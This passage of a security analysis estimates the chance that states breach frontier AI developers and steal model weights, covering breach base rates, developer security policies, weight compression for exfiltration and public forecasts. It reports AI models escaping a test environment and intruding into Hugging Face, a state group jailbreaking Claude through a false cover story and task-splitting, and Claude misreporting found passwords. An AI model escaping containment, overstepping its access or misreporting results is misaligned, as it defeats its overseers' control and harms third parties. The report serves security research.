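The attackers' own files would be the best evidence for d. If a leak from one hacking group listed 20 technology companies it had broken into, and eight of them were already on record as victims of a state, d for that group would be about 0.4. The documents Edward Snowden leaked allowed such a comparison for the tapping of Google's and Yahoo's cables, which was not public until then, but one operation is too few to give a rate. Groups whose files leak may also be easier to catch than others, so estimates from leaks would tend to be too high.

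The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that American cloud providers report every suspected state intrusion to the US government, even where no rule requires it. If they all did, the government could publish a yearly total without naming anyone. Dividing the number of publicly known cases by that total would show what share of detected breaches become public, but not how many breaches go undetected.

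To estimate how often it detects breaches, a company can hire outside experts to imitate a state group and record how often its own staff notice. If staff catch the testers in six exercises out of ten, 60 percent is a starting estimate, though probably too high if the testers have less time and money than a state. Companies can also find missed breaches by searching for newly discovered malware. After Google published its findings on BRICKSTORM, for example, they could check old systems for a back door they had not known to look for. The share of companies that found one would show how common these missed breaches were, but only if those that found nothing also reported their results.

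Keeping logs for longer would help every later investigation. The Board wants cloud providers to keep records of all access to their signing keys for as long as each key is in use and at least two years afterwards. It suggests keeping some kinds of log for ten years or more. With such records, Microsoft might have been able to determine when its key was stolen, or at least to rule out some years.

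## How AI developers compare with the breached firms

The breach rate above describes Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Meta between 2009 and 2025. Applying it unchanged to a frontier AI developer means assuming that the developer is about as hard to break into as those firms were, that states want its secrets about as much, and that hackers will be no better in the next few years than they were in the last 17. None of these assumptions is quite right, and they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

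### Google DeepMind and the younger companies

Google DeepMind is part of Google, one of the five firms, so Google's record applies to it directly. It benefits from the login system and hardware keys that Google introduced after Aurora. A reasonable starting estimate is a 13 percent chance of a breach over five years. That figure counts only the years since the rebuild and is not yet corrected for hidden breaches.

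That figure leaves out insiders such as Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied confidential material about the chips and software Google uses to train AI. He pasted it into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means theft intended to benefit a foreign government. His case shows that a firm can keep intruders out for years and still lose AI secrets to an employee.

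OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger than the breached firms and have grown very quickly. They rent much of their computing from cloud providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a state could reach them through a provider as well as through their own networks. Storm-0558 read the State Department's email this way, without entering the department's own network.

Renting can also make a young company safer. If it built its own data centres, it would have to secure them itself, and few start-ups could match the specialised hardware that large providers use to protect keys. Whether renting raises or lowers the risk depends on the provider and on what the developer would have built instead.

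### Less old software, but faster growth

The best reason to expect AI developers to do better than Microsoft is that they are younger and smaller. Several of Microsoft's breaches depended on things it had forgotten or put off replacing, such as a signing key from 2016 and an old test account without multifactor authentication. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it cannot have a key that old. A smaller company also has fewer employees for an attacker to trick and fewer systems to track.

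Fast growth weakens this advantage. Every new employee, tool and supplier brings accounts that someone must remember to close later. Cloudflare was only 14 years old in 2023 when it overlooked four of the thousands of credentials it had to replace, and an intruder used them to get in. Buying another company can also bring in a compromised computer, as happened at Microsoft with the Affirmed engineer's laptop.

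Research is also easier when people can read one another's code and experiment freely with models, but security staff want to restrict this access. Some safety measures widen access further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to sharing its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, including details of training methods that it may remove from the public versions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's. Both measures make it harder for the company to hide a danger, which is a good reason to have them, but they also give a spy more people to target, some of whom work for other organisations.

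### What developers promise to withstand

Under the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether its security made a model "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. This standard, ASL-3, covered state groups that use broad, untargeted methods, but not those that single out Anthropic. It also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, such as employees whom a foreign government has bribed or threatened. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The May 2025 exclusions cover much of what this comparison is about, though outsiders can learn more from them than from a vague promise of strong security.

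Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate protections were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page in early December 2026.

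In that version, Anthropic's own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had started those projects by April. Security at about RAND's level four appears only in its recommendations for the industry, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Some of its commitments depend on what its competitors are doing. For example, if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of them with a model able to automate AI research, it would delay development until it could make a strong case, along the lines of its recommendations, that it had contained the risk.

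Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument makes sense when assessing the danger to the world, because a thief who cannot get Anthropic's model may steal a similar one from another developer. It is irrelevant to whether a state can break into Anthropic, which depends on the company's own defences.

Even the recommendation may be too weak for its stated aim. Anthropic says that theft of the weights should not make any group, including those backed by top-tier states, much more able to cause a catastrophe. It says that meeting this aim would probably require about security level four. But only level five addresses leading states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

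Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly level two for most of the dangerous capabilities it covered, level three for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level four for models that could automate it.

Anthropic's more specific plans are easier to compare with past breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it intended to use for ASL-3, many of which it already had. Staff would get access to the weights only for a limited time, after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and confirming the request with a hardware device. A single stolen login token, like the one Storm-0558 took from the Affirmed engineer, would not be enough to reach the weights. Anthropic also planned to let only approved programs run on employees' computers and to scan outside software packages before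 downloading them, which might have stopped the Axios back door. It planned to set out fake model weights to expose intruders who opened them. These decoys are valuable because customers cannot notice when weights are copied, as the State Department noticed intruders in its email.

These were non-binding descriptions of plans, and most of the strictest controls protect the model weights. The breach rate includes any intrusion that reaches internal communications, which those controls would protect less.

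The outside estimates of developers' security are rougher. RAND's 2024 judgement that level five was out of reach is based on interviews, and the 2026 press accounts that put OpenAI and Anthropic around or below level three are second-hand. More importantly, nobody has published a rating of Google in 2009 or Microsoft in 2023 on the same scale. The estimates suggest that an ordinary state operation would have a good chance of breaching these developers, but not that the developers are easier to breach than Microsoft was.

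### Known breaches of AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024). Metz's sources said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and saw no need to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no customer information.

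The breach reached internal communications, which is deep enough to include it in the main count if a state had been responsible. OpenAI's judgement that no state was responsible is the only one available, and under the rule used for Cloudflare it should stand. But neither the FBI nor outside researchers were involved, so nobody else could check it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later wrote Situational Awareness, told the board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

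In the known breaches from 2026, attackers reached OpenAI twice through software libraries and stole source code from Meta, which trains its own large models. Only the breach through the Axios library has been publicly linked to a state. There is no public evidence that a state has reached internal communications or anything deeper at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Together, the two companies have gone about eight firm-years without such a breach since the start of 2023. If they had been breached at the five large companies' average rate, and their breaches had been as likely to become public, the chance of this clean record would be about 57 percent. It would be 89 percent at the rate of the four firms other than Microsoft, but only about 10 percent at Microsoft's rate. On these assumptions, the record is strong evidence that the developers have been breached less often than Microsoft.

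The assumption about publicity is doubtful, because OpenAI kept its one known breach of this depth quiet for more than a year. If a developer's breaches are only half as likely to become public, the chance that it would have a clean public record at Microsoft's breach rate rises to 31 percent. Someone who started with even odds that a developer resembles Microsoft or the other four firms would then put the chance that it resembles Microsoft at about 25 percent. Their estimate of the five-year risk, before correcting for hidden breaches, would fall from 43 to about 26 percent.

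Even this may be too reassuring about the future, because the models of 2023 were worth much less to a state than today's. Public records should become more informative, though. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed for a planned Nasdaq listing. Once listed, the company would have to tell investors about any material breach.

### An intrusion by OpenAI's own models

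In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the agents run code on one of the company's machines. From there they collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models.

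When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which model had powered the agents. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. No government had directed them, so this was not a state breach, although it looked like one at first. Even if a state had been responsible, the incident would not count as a breach of a frontier developer, because Hugging Face hosts models rather than training frontier ones.

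The intrusion is still evidence about OpenAI's defences. A developer testing a model's hacking skills should expect it to look for a way out of the test environment, yet these models found one. If software in a test environment can reach the internet, an intruder there may be able to send files out by the same route. But even a company with perfectly sealed test environments can have its email stolen by someone who guesses a password.

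Developers have begun to treat containment as a reason to slow down. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was using the delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could extend it if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. The delay is a costly sign that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but the safeguards concern what its models might do to others. Some of the same work would also hinder spies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists the security of model weights among the measures for blocking harmful behaviour by its models.

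### What states want from an AI developer

The clearest public case of a suspected state group targeting a developer's staff is one that OpenAI reported in October 2024. It said that SweetSpecter, a group it believed to be based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with a fault and emailed malware to employees' work and personal addresses. OpenAI said its defences had stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. This case and the more recent impersonation of an Anthropic employee show that state-linked hackers are interested in AI developers and the people around them, though neither is evidence of a break-in.

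Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence. According to Zhou, it includes claims about cyber threats among the company's China-related risks. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the mention shows little about how often anyone attacks Anthropic.

A state that wants a good model may not need to break in, because it can train its own model on another model's answers as an ordinary customer, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Opening accounts is cheaper than a year-long hacking operation, and the penalty for getting caught is usually a closed account. If distillation gives a state most of what it wants, there should be fewer break-ins.

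But distillation cannot provide everything a break-in might. It works only on models that outsiders can query, and developers use some models only internally, either before release or permanently. The copy is also usually worse than the original, and the original's answers reveal little about how the developer trained it. A state with its own chips and engineers may value the training methods more than the weights, for the reasons Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave. If developers get better at blocking distillation, breaking in becomes more attractive.

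Developers also hold their users' conversations, which a state cannot get through distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems at the start of 2026. Many of them type things they would otherwise put in an email. In the Google, Yahoo and Microsoft cases, the hackers used or hoped to use what they stole to read the mail of activists, officials and other people of interest. A developer with a large chatbot business is an attractive target for the same reason, regardless of how much a state values its models.

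State interest is a reason to estimate a higher breach rate for AI developers than for the four firms other than Microsoft, but how much higher is less clear. States clearly want frontier models, but there is little public evidence of attempts to break in, and governments have wanted Microsoft's mailboxes for much longer.

### AI in attack and defence

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping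 in only for a few important decisions.

Anthropic said the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic was well placed to describe the campaign because it had records of what the group asked Claude to do. But it did not name the victims, so the case table cannot include any technology companies among them.

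Saving labour lets a group try more often. Suppose a group has enough staff for two operations a year against one developer, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 10 percent. If AI does 80 percent of the work, the same people could run ten operations, and the chance rises to about 40 percent. This assumes that the operations are independent and that labour is the only limit. But a developer that catches the first few attempts will be harder to surprise, and good openings may also run out.

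Models have since become better at hacking. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of this ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This difference somewhat favours attackers, because publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was. An attacker who can quickly turn that information into a working attack can hit every customer who has not yet installed the fix.

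State hackers do not depend on American companies for such tools. The group behind the ConnectWise campaign used ARTEX to attack thousands of Microsoft customers' systems. Anthropic can notice when a group uses Claude and close its accounts, but no developer can do this when hackers run a model on their own computers.

Defenders also use AI. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before wider release so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, which would normally have taken days.

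Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. A frontier developer does not have this problem, because it can use its own strongest models without the restrictions that apply to customers. Anthropic's policy describes a plan to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

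Faster detection could make a large difference. In the earlier example, a group that needed 60 days had about a 71 percent chance of leaving unnoticed. If AI monitoring halved the median dwell time for espionage to 61 days, that chance would fall to about 51 percent. Even if the group were discovered, it might already have copied something valuable.

Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Developers probably gain more than most companies, because they have the best models first and staff who know how to use them. But they must also fix the flaws the models find, and an attacker needs only one that they have not yet fixed. The rate of breaches seems more likely to rise modestly than to fall, at least until the backlog of old flaws shrinks.

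### Outside auditors

Auditors could soon provide better evidence about developers' defences. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

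The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also concern model safety, and it is unclear whether the auditors will examine defences against spies. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although developers rent computing power from both.

The kind of audit matters as much as its date. Anthropic's policy already provides for a roughly annual review by an outside firm, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Microsoft could have passed such a review of its consumer keys in 2022 if its procedures did not require anyone to replace the keys. A forecaster would learn much more if the auditors hired skilled hackers to try to reach a developer's email, code and weights, and then published how far the hackers got.

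### Which way each factor moves the rate

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the reasons to estimate a higher rate than that of the four firms other than Microsoft outweigh the reasons to use the same rate, mainly because of state interest and better attack tools. The evidence does not justify a rate as high as Microsoft's. The estimate for Google DeepMind should start lower because of Google's record, though the same two factors apply. The directions in the table are relative to the four firms, except in the first row, where they are relative to Microsoft.

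| Factor | Effect on the rate | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less old software and fewer forgotten accounts | Down | Moderate; old systems played a part in several Microsoft breaches |
| Google's rebuilt defences (Google DeepMind only) | Down | Moderate; one known breach in 17 years, but some may be hidden |
| Fast growth and open research culture | Up | Weak; mostly inferred from other firms |
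| Rented computing | Unclear | Weak; depends on the provider |
| Policies that don't promise to stop targeted state attacks | Up | Moderate; clear about aims, less so about actual defences |
| No known state breach at OpenAI or Anthropic beyond a foothold | Down | Weak; short record, and OpenAI kept a breach quiet |
| State demand for models, methods and conversations | Up | Strong for demand, weak for attempted break-ins |
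| Distillation as a cheaper route | Down | Weak; nobody has shown that it replaces break-ins |
| AI-assisted attacks | Up | Strong that states use AI, weak on how much it helps |
| AI-assisted defence | Down | Weak; promising individual cases |
| Outside auditors | None yet | None until they report results |

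## From a network breach to stolen weights

An intruder who has reached a developer's source code must still get to the weights and copy them to a computer outside the company's control before anyone stops him. The chance that a state steals a model is therefore the chance of a deep breach multiplied by the share of deep breaches in which the intruder copies the weights out.

### An estimate from the record

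There is no public record of states trying to steal frontier model weights, so the closest substitute is how often intruders obtained another kind of critical secret. Four known state breaches at the five large companies reached at least source code: Aurora at Google, and SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft. Only Storm-0558 is known to have obtained a critical secret, the signing key. The Jeffreys prior adds half a success and half a failure to this one success in four, which gives an estimate of (1 + 0.5)/(4 + 1), or 30 percent.

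If half of all breaches become public, the corrected chance of a breach this deep is 39 percent over five years. If 30 percent of such breaches reach the weights, the chance that a state steals one developer's weights within five years is about 12 percent (0.39 × 0.30). This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. It falls to 4 percent if only 10 percent of deep breaches reach the weights, and rises to 20 percent if half do. Even that range may be too narrow, because four cases are compatible with shares from about 5 to 65 percent.

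Counting breaches differently changes the result less than one might expect. The main count has six breaches, and still only one reached a critical secret, so the share falls to 21 percent. But the corrected chance of such a breach is higher, at 51 percent, and multiplying the two gives an 11 percent chance of theft. Among all 20 breaches in the case table, 13 reached source code or deeper and four of those reached a critical secret, a share of 32 percent. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, since people remember breaches partly because the intruders took something important. The choice of comparison firms matters more. For a developer that resembles the four firms other than Microsoft, the corrected chance of a breach is 19 percent and the chance of theft is about 6 percent.

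Simple multiplication also counts only one chance to reach the weights, however many times the intruders breach the company. Allowing for repeated breaches raises the result from 12 percent to about 14 percent.

The 30 percent depends on both how many intruders want the critical secret and how many of those can get it, and we cannot separate the two from the record. Midnight Blizzard began by looking for information about itself in Microsoft's email, and nobody knows whether it tried to obtain a signing key. Intruders at an AI developer might want users' conversations or research plans rather than the weights. If half of them wanted the weights and 60 percent of those succeeded, the share would be 30 percent, and it would rise to 60 percent if all of them wanted the weights.

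Known cases may also overstate how often intruders steal signing keys rather than source code. A thief has to use a stolen key on the victim's own servers, where somebody may notice, but can study copied code on other computers. Thefts of code may therefore be more likely to stay hidden.

### How weights differ from a signing key

A signing key fits in a couple of kilobytes, so an intruder could send it out in an ordinary email. Dean expected the weights of a leading model to take up about eight terabytes by the end of 2026, roughly four billion times as much. Sending eight terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about a week.

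Because weights are much larger than keys, developers can help protect them by limiting outgoing traffic, a defence that hardly works for keys. Servers that answer questions in text send out very little data, so a developer can set the limit at what its customers need. A thief must then either break the limit, which should set off an alarm, or copy the weights slowly and risk discovery for longer. Dean thought the main challenge in reaching level three for weights was restricting fast connections out of data centres. Keeping the limit low is harder if a model also produces images, speech or video.

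But keys are easier to protect than weights. A hardware security module can sign tokens without releasing the key. RAND proposes something similar for weights, since most users and programs need only a model's answers and can get them through an interface that prevents copying. The chips running the model still need the weights, however, so developers have to load them on many machines and keep them online at all hours, often in data centres that belong to other companies. Researchers also need to work with the weights. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer could do so in late 2024.

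A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of its model the way Microsoft disabled its stolen key. This gives a state a reason to spend more on the theft, though it doesn't make the theft easier. But a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, so a state that wants to stay at the frontier would have to steal again.

Security reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. These ratings concern the protection of weights specifically, so they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the size of the files to prevent theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave the Financial Times a similar judgement. If the ratings are right,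 a state group that is already deep in the network and wants the weights would have a good chance of taking them.

The size of the weights is a reason for a lower estimate than 30 percent and the ratings are a reason for a higher one, but neither is precise enough to justify changing the central figure.

### How compression weakens the protection

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights before sending them. Companies commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply, but those copies have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further because he can repair the damage later with additional training on his own computers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated that weights can be compressed this way by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, and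 that this could cut the time needed to get them out from months to days.

The evidence is better for 16-fold compression than for 100-fold. Brown and colleagues compressed an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to about a sixteenth of its size, then repaired it by training it on roughly 0.01 percent as much data as its makers had used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model that started with random parameters and received the same training scored no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

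A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent after roughly tenfold compression and a shorter repair. For the highest compression ratios, the researchers measured how closely the compressed parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but did not test how well the model worked afterwards. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress. If that holds for frontier models, which they did not test, the size of the weights will offer less protection against theft than it seems to.

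The compression ratios are also measured against the full-size file. If a developer's servers hold a copy that is already a quarter of that size, compressing it to a sixteenth of the full size cuts the transfer time only by a factor of four.

How much compression helps the thief depends on how closely the developer watches its servers. Suppose copying the full weights would take 180 days, and thirtyfold compression cuts this to six. If the developer has a 2 percent chance of noticing the transfer each day, the thief finishes unnoticed about 3 percent of the time without compression and 89 percent with it. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of only 0.1 percent. At that rate the thief would finish unnoticed 84 percent of the time even without compression, so better monitoring would be more urgent than any change to the files.

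Their calculation starts with an intruder who already controls a server holding unencrypted weights. It therefore covers only the last step of a theft, and its success rates cannot replace the 30 percent.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training made the numbers less alike and so harder to summarise. The gain was modest, at 3 to 10 percent.
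- **Changing the weights continually.** The developer keeps rearranging the numbers in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. A thief could undo much of this for a single layer of the model, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.
- **Watermarking.** The developer hides a mark in the weights that records where and when each copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training.

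The researchers considered the watermark the most promising because it is effective and requires few resources. But it doesn't prevent theft, and they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. It would be most useful if the stolen file turned up in public or on a rival's servers. If a government ran the model only in its own secret data centres, the developer would have nothing to inspect.

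Limits on outgoing data remain valuable even if compression works as well as Brown and colleagues think. They call such limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. If compression shrinks the file by some factor, a developer can cut the permitted outgoing traffic by the same factor so that stealing the weights takes as long as before, provided it can still serve its customers.

### Research methods are easier to steal

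None of this protects research methods, which are small enough to fit into a message. Dean compared stealing a kilobyte of important research notes with stealing two terabytes of weights a month and put the difference at about a million times, though those figures differ by a factor of two billion.

For the same reason, deep breaches should expose methods much more often than weights. The risk to research methods is therefore closer to the 39 percent than to the 12 percent, and it may be closer still to the main count's 51 percent. But an intruder may get only incomplete information from staff discussions. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that the breach of OpenAI's staff forum apparently exposed no training data or algorithms.

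A spy may not need to break into the network. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Constantin quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and will probably continue to. Employees can also give methods away without meaning to, at a conference or over dinner. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which could pick up an explanation of a training method but not a file of weights.

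Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing up knowledge, so that few employees know a whole method and few computers hold it. This slows research, because researchers can't discuss problems as freely. At the highest levels, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. OpenAI and Meta have taken some steps towards dividing up knowledge. According to Constantin, who relays another Financial Times report, OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and most of Meta's staff cannot enter the building where its Superintelligence Lab works.

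Insiders can also steal weights, but the breach rate counts only network intrusions. The 12 percent figure is therefore too low as an estimate of theft by all routes. It is unclear how much too low, because the case record has no comparable count of insiders working for states.

### What RAND's feasibility scores measure

RAND listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and military takeover. It asked experts to score the feasibility of each method from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of its five levels of attacker.

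Each RAND score rates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, equivalent to level one. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he needs several others to finish the theft. A high score for state attackers therefore does not necessarily mean a high probability of theft. If a theft takes four steps and each has a 70 percent chance of success, the whole theft succeeds about 24 percent of the time.

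The scores overstate the chance that a single operation would steal a frontier developer's weights, because frontier developers have better security than RAND's average company and a complete theft is harder than any one of its steps. But a developer may face many operations over five years. RAND also warns that the experts may have underestimated the threat, because states have methods that outsiders have not yet discovered.

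Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND combined their numbers and remarks into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a strict average. The resulting scores are adequate for their main purpose, deciding which defences belong at each security level. For example, eight of the methods were probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states, so a company needs to defend against them only if it wants to stop states. But the scores do not give a probability that can be compared with the 12 percent.

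RAND's study covers mimicking a model as well as stealing it, so its list also includes distillation, which the calculation above excludes. The distillation campaigns that the NSA, CISA and FBI attribute to six Chinese companies would therefore count as attacks under RAND's definition, even though nobody stole a file.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop if progress were very fast. Dean's forecast is its security supplement. In the scenario, China steals the leading American developer's most advanced model in early 2027. Dean gives no probability for this theft, which is one step in a longer story, so the date is better read as a plausible time for a theft than as a prediction that one will occur.

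The theft Dean forecast is not due yet, but some of Dean's predictions for the period before it can already be checked. Dean predicted that the leading American developer would protect its weights at level two through 2025 and reach level three by December 2026. The reported reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic are close to that. A version of the forecast that used fractional levels put the leading developer at 3.3 by now, which looks slightly optimistic. The comparison is rough because Dean's level three requires a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt, and the reviewers may have applied a looser standard.

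Dean also expected China to start combining its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026. The American agencies' September 2026 advisory still describes six separate companies, each copying American models. It gives no sign of a merger, though early steps towards one might not be visible from outside.

The supplement includes a poll from a November 2024 workshop on AI security. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. The 78 percent who agreed thought a theft was more likely than not, which does not mean the probability of a theft is 78 percent. People who attend such workshops also tend to worry about the problem more than other experts do.

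The poll asked about theft from any American company, while the 12 percent is for a single developer, so the two conflict less than they seem to. If five developers each had an independent 12 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 47 percent. At 20 percent each, it would be 67 percent. Shared suppliers and attackers would make the thefts less independent and lower both figures somewhat, but the participants' view is compatible with the upper part of the range.

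### A public forecasting question

In May 2026, the price on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, implied a 41 percent chance that a major AI developer would disclose a theft of its model weights. The question, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...*, resolves as yes if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attackers stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. The attack must have happened after the question opened, about two and a half years before May 2026.

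This is far above what the breach record suggests. If each developer's 12 percent risk over five years were spread evenly, four developers would have about a 6 percent chance of at least one theft in the remaining seven and a half months of 2026, and some thefts would stay secret. The question also counts thefts by criminals and any earlier theft that a company disclosed in time, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

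The market was too small for its price to mean much. It had 36 traders, and a single bet of 78 units of play money moved the price from about 43 to 40 percent. The automated trader that placed this bet had estimated the probability at 18 percent, noting that no incident disclosed so far had met the question's terms. With less than four weeks left and no qualifying announcement known, the May price looks too high.

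| Estimate | What it counts | Whose weights | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation from past breaches | Theft by a state through a network breach, public or not | One developer | Five years | 12% (4–20%) |
| RAND's scores | A step towards the weights | An average technology firm at SL1 | One operation | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| Dean's scenario | Theft by China | The leading US developer | Early 2027 | No probability given |
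| Workshop poll reported by Dean | Theft by any state | Any US company | Before 2030 | 21 of 27 thought it most likely |
| Manifold question | Disclosed theft by any hacker | Any of four developers | Before 2027 | 41% in May 2026 |

### Known thefts

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Leading models have leaked in other ways. In 2024 RAND knew of one, or arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were then among the best, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

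The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief can run a stolen model without touching the developer's systems again. In January 2025, ten participants in another workshop that Dean cites considered a scenario in which a state steals American model weights in 2027. On average, they gave the US government a 47 percent chance of discovering the theft within a month.
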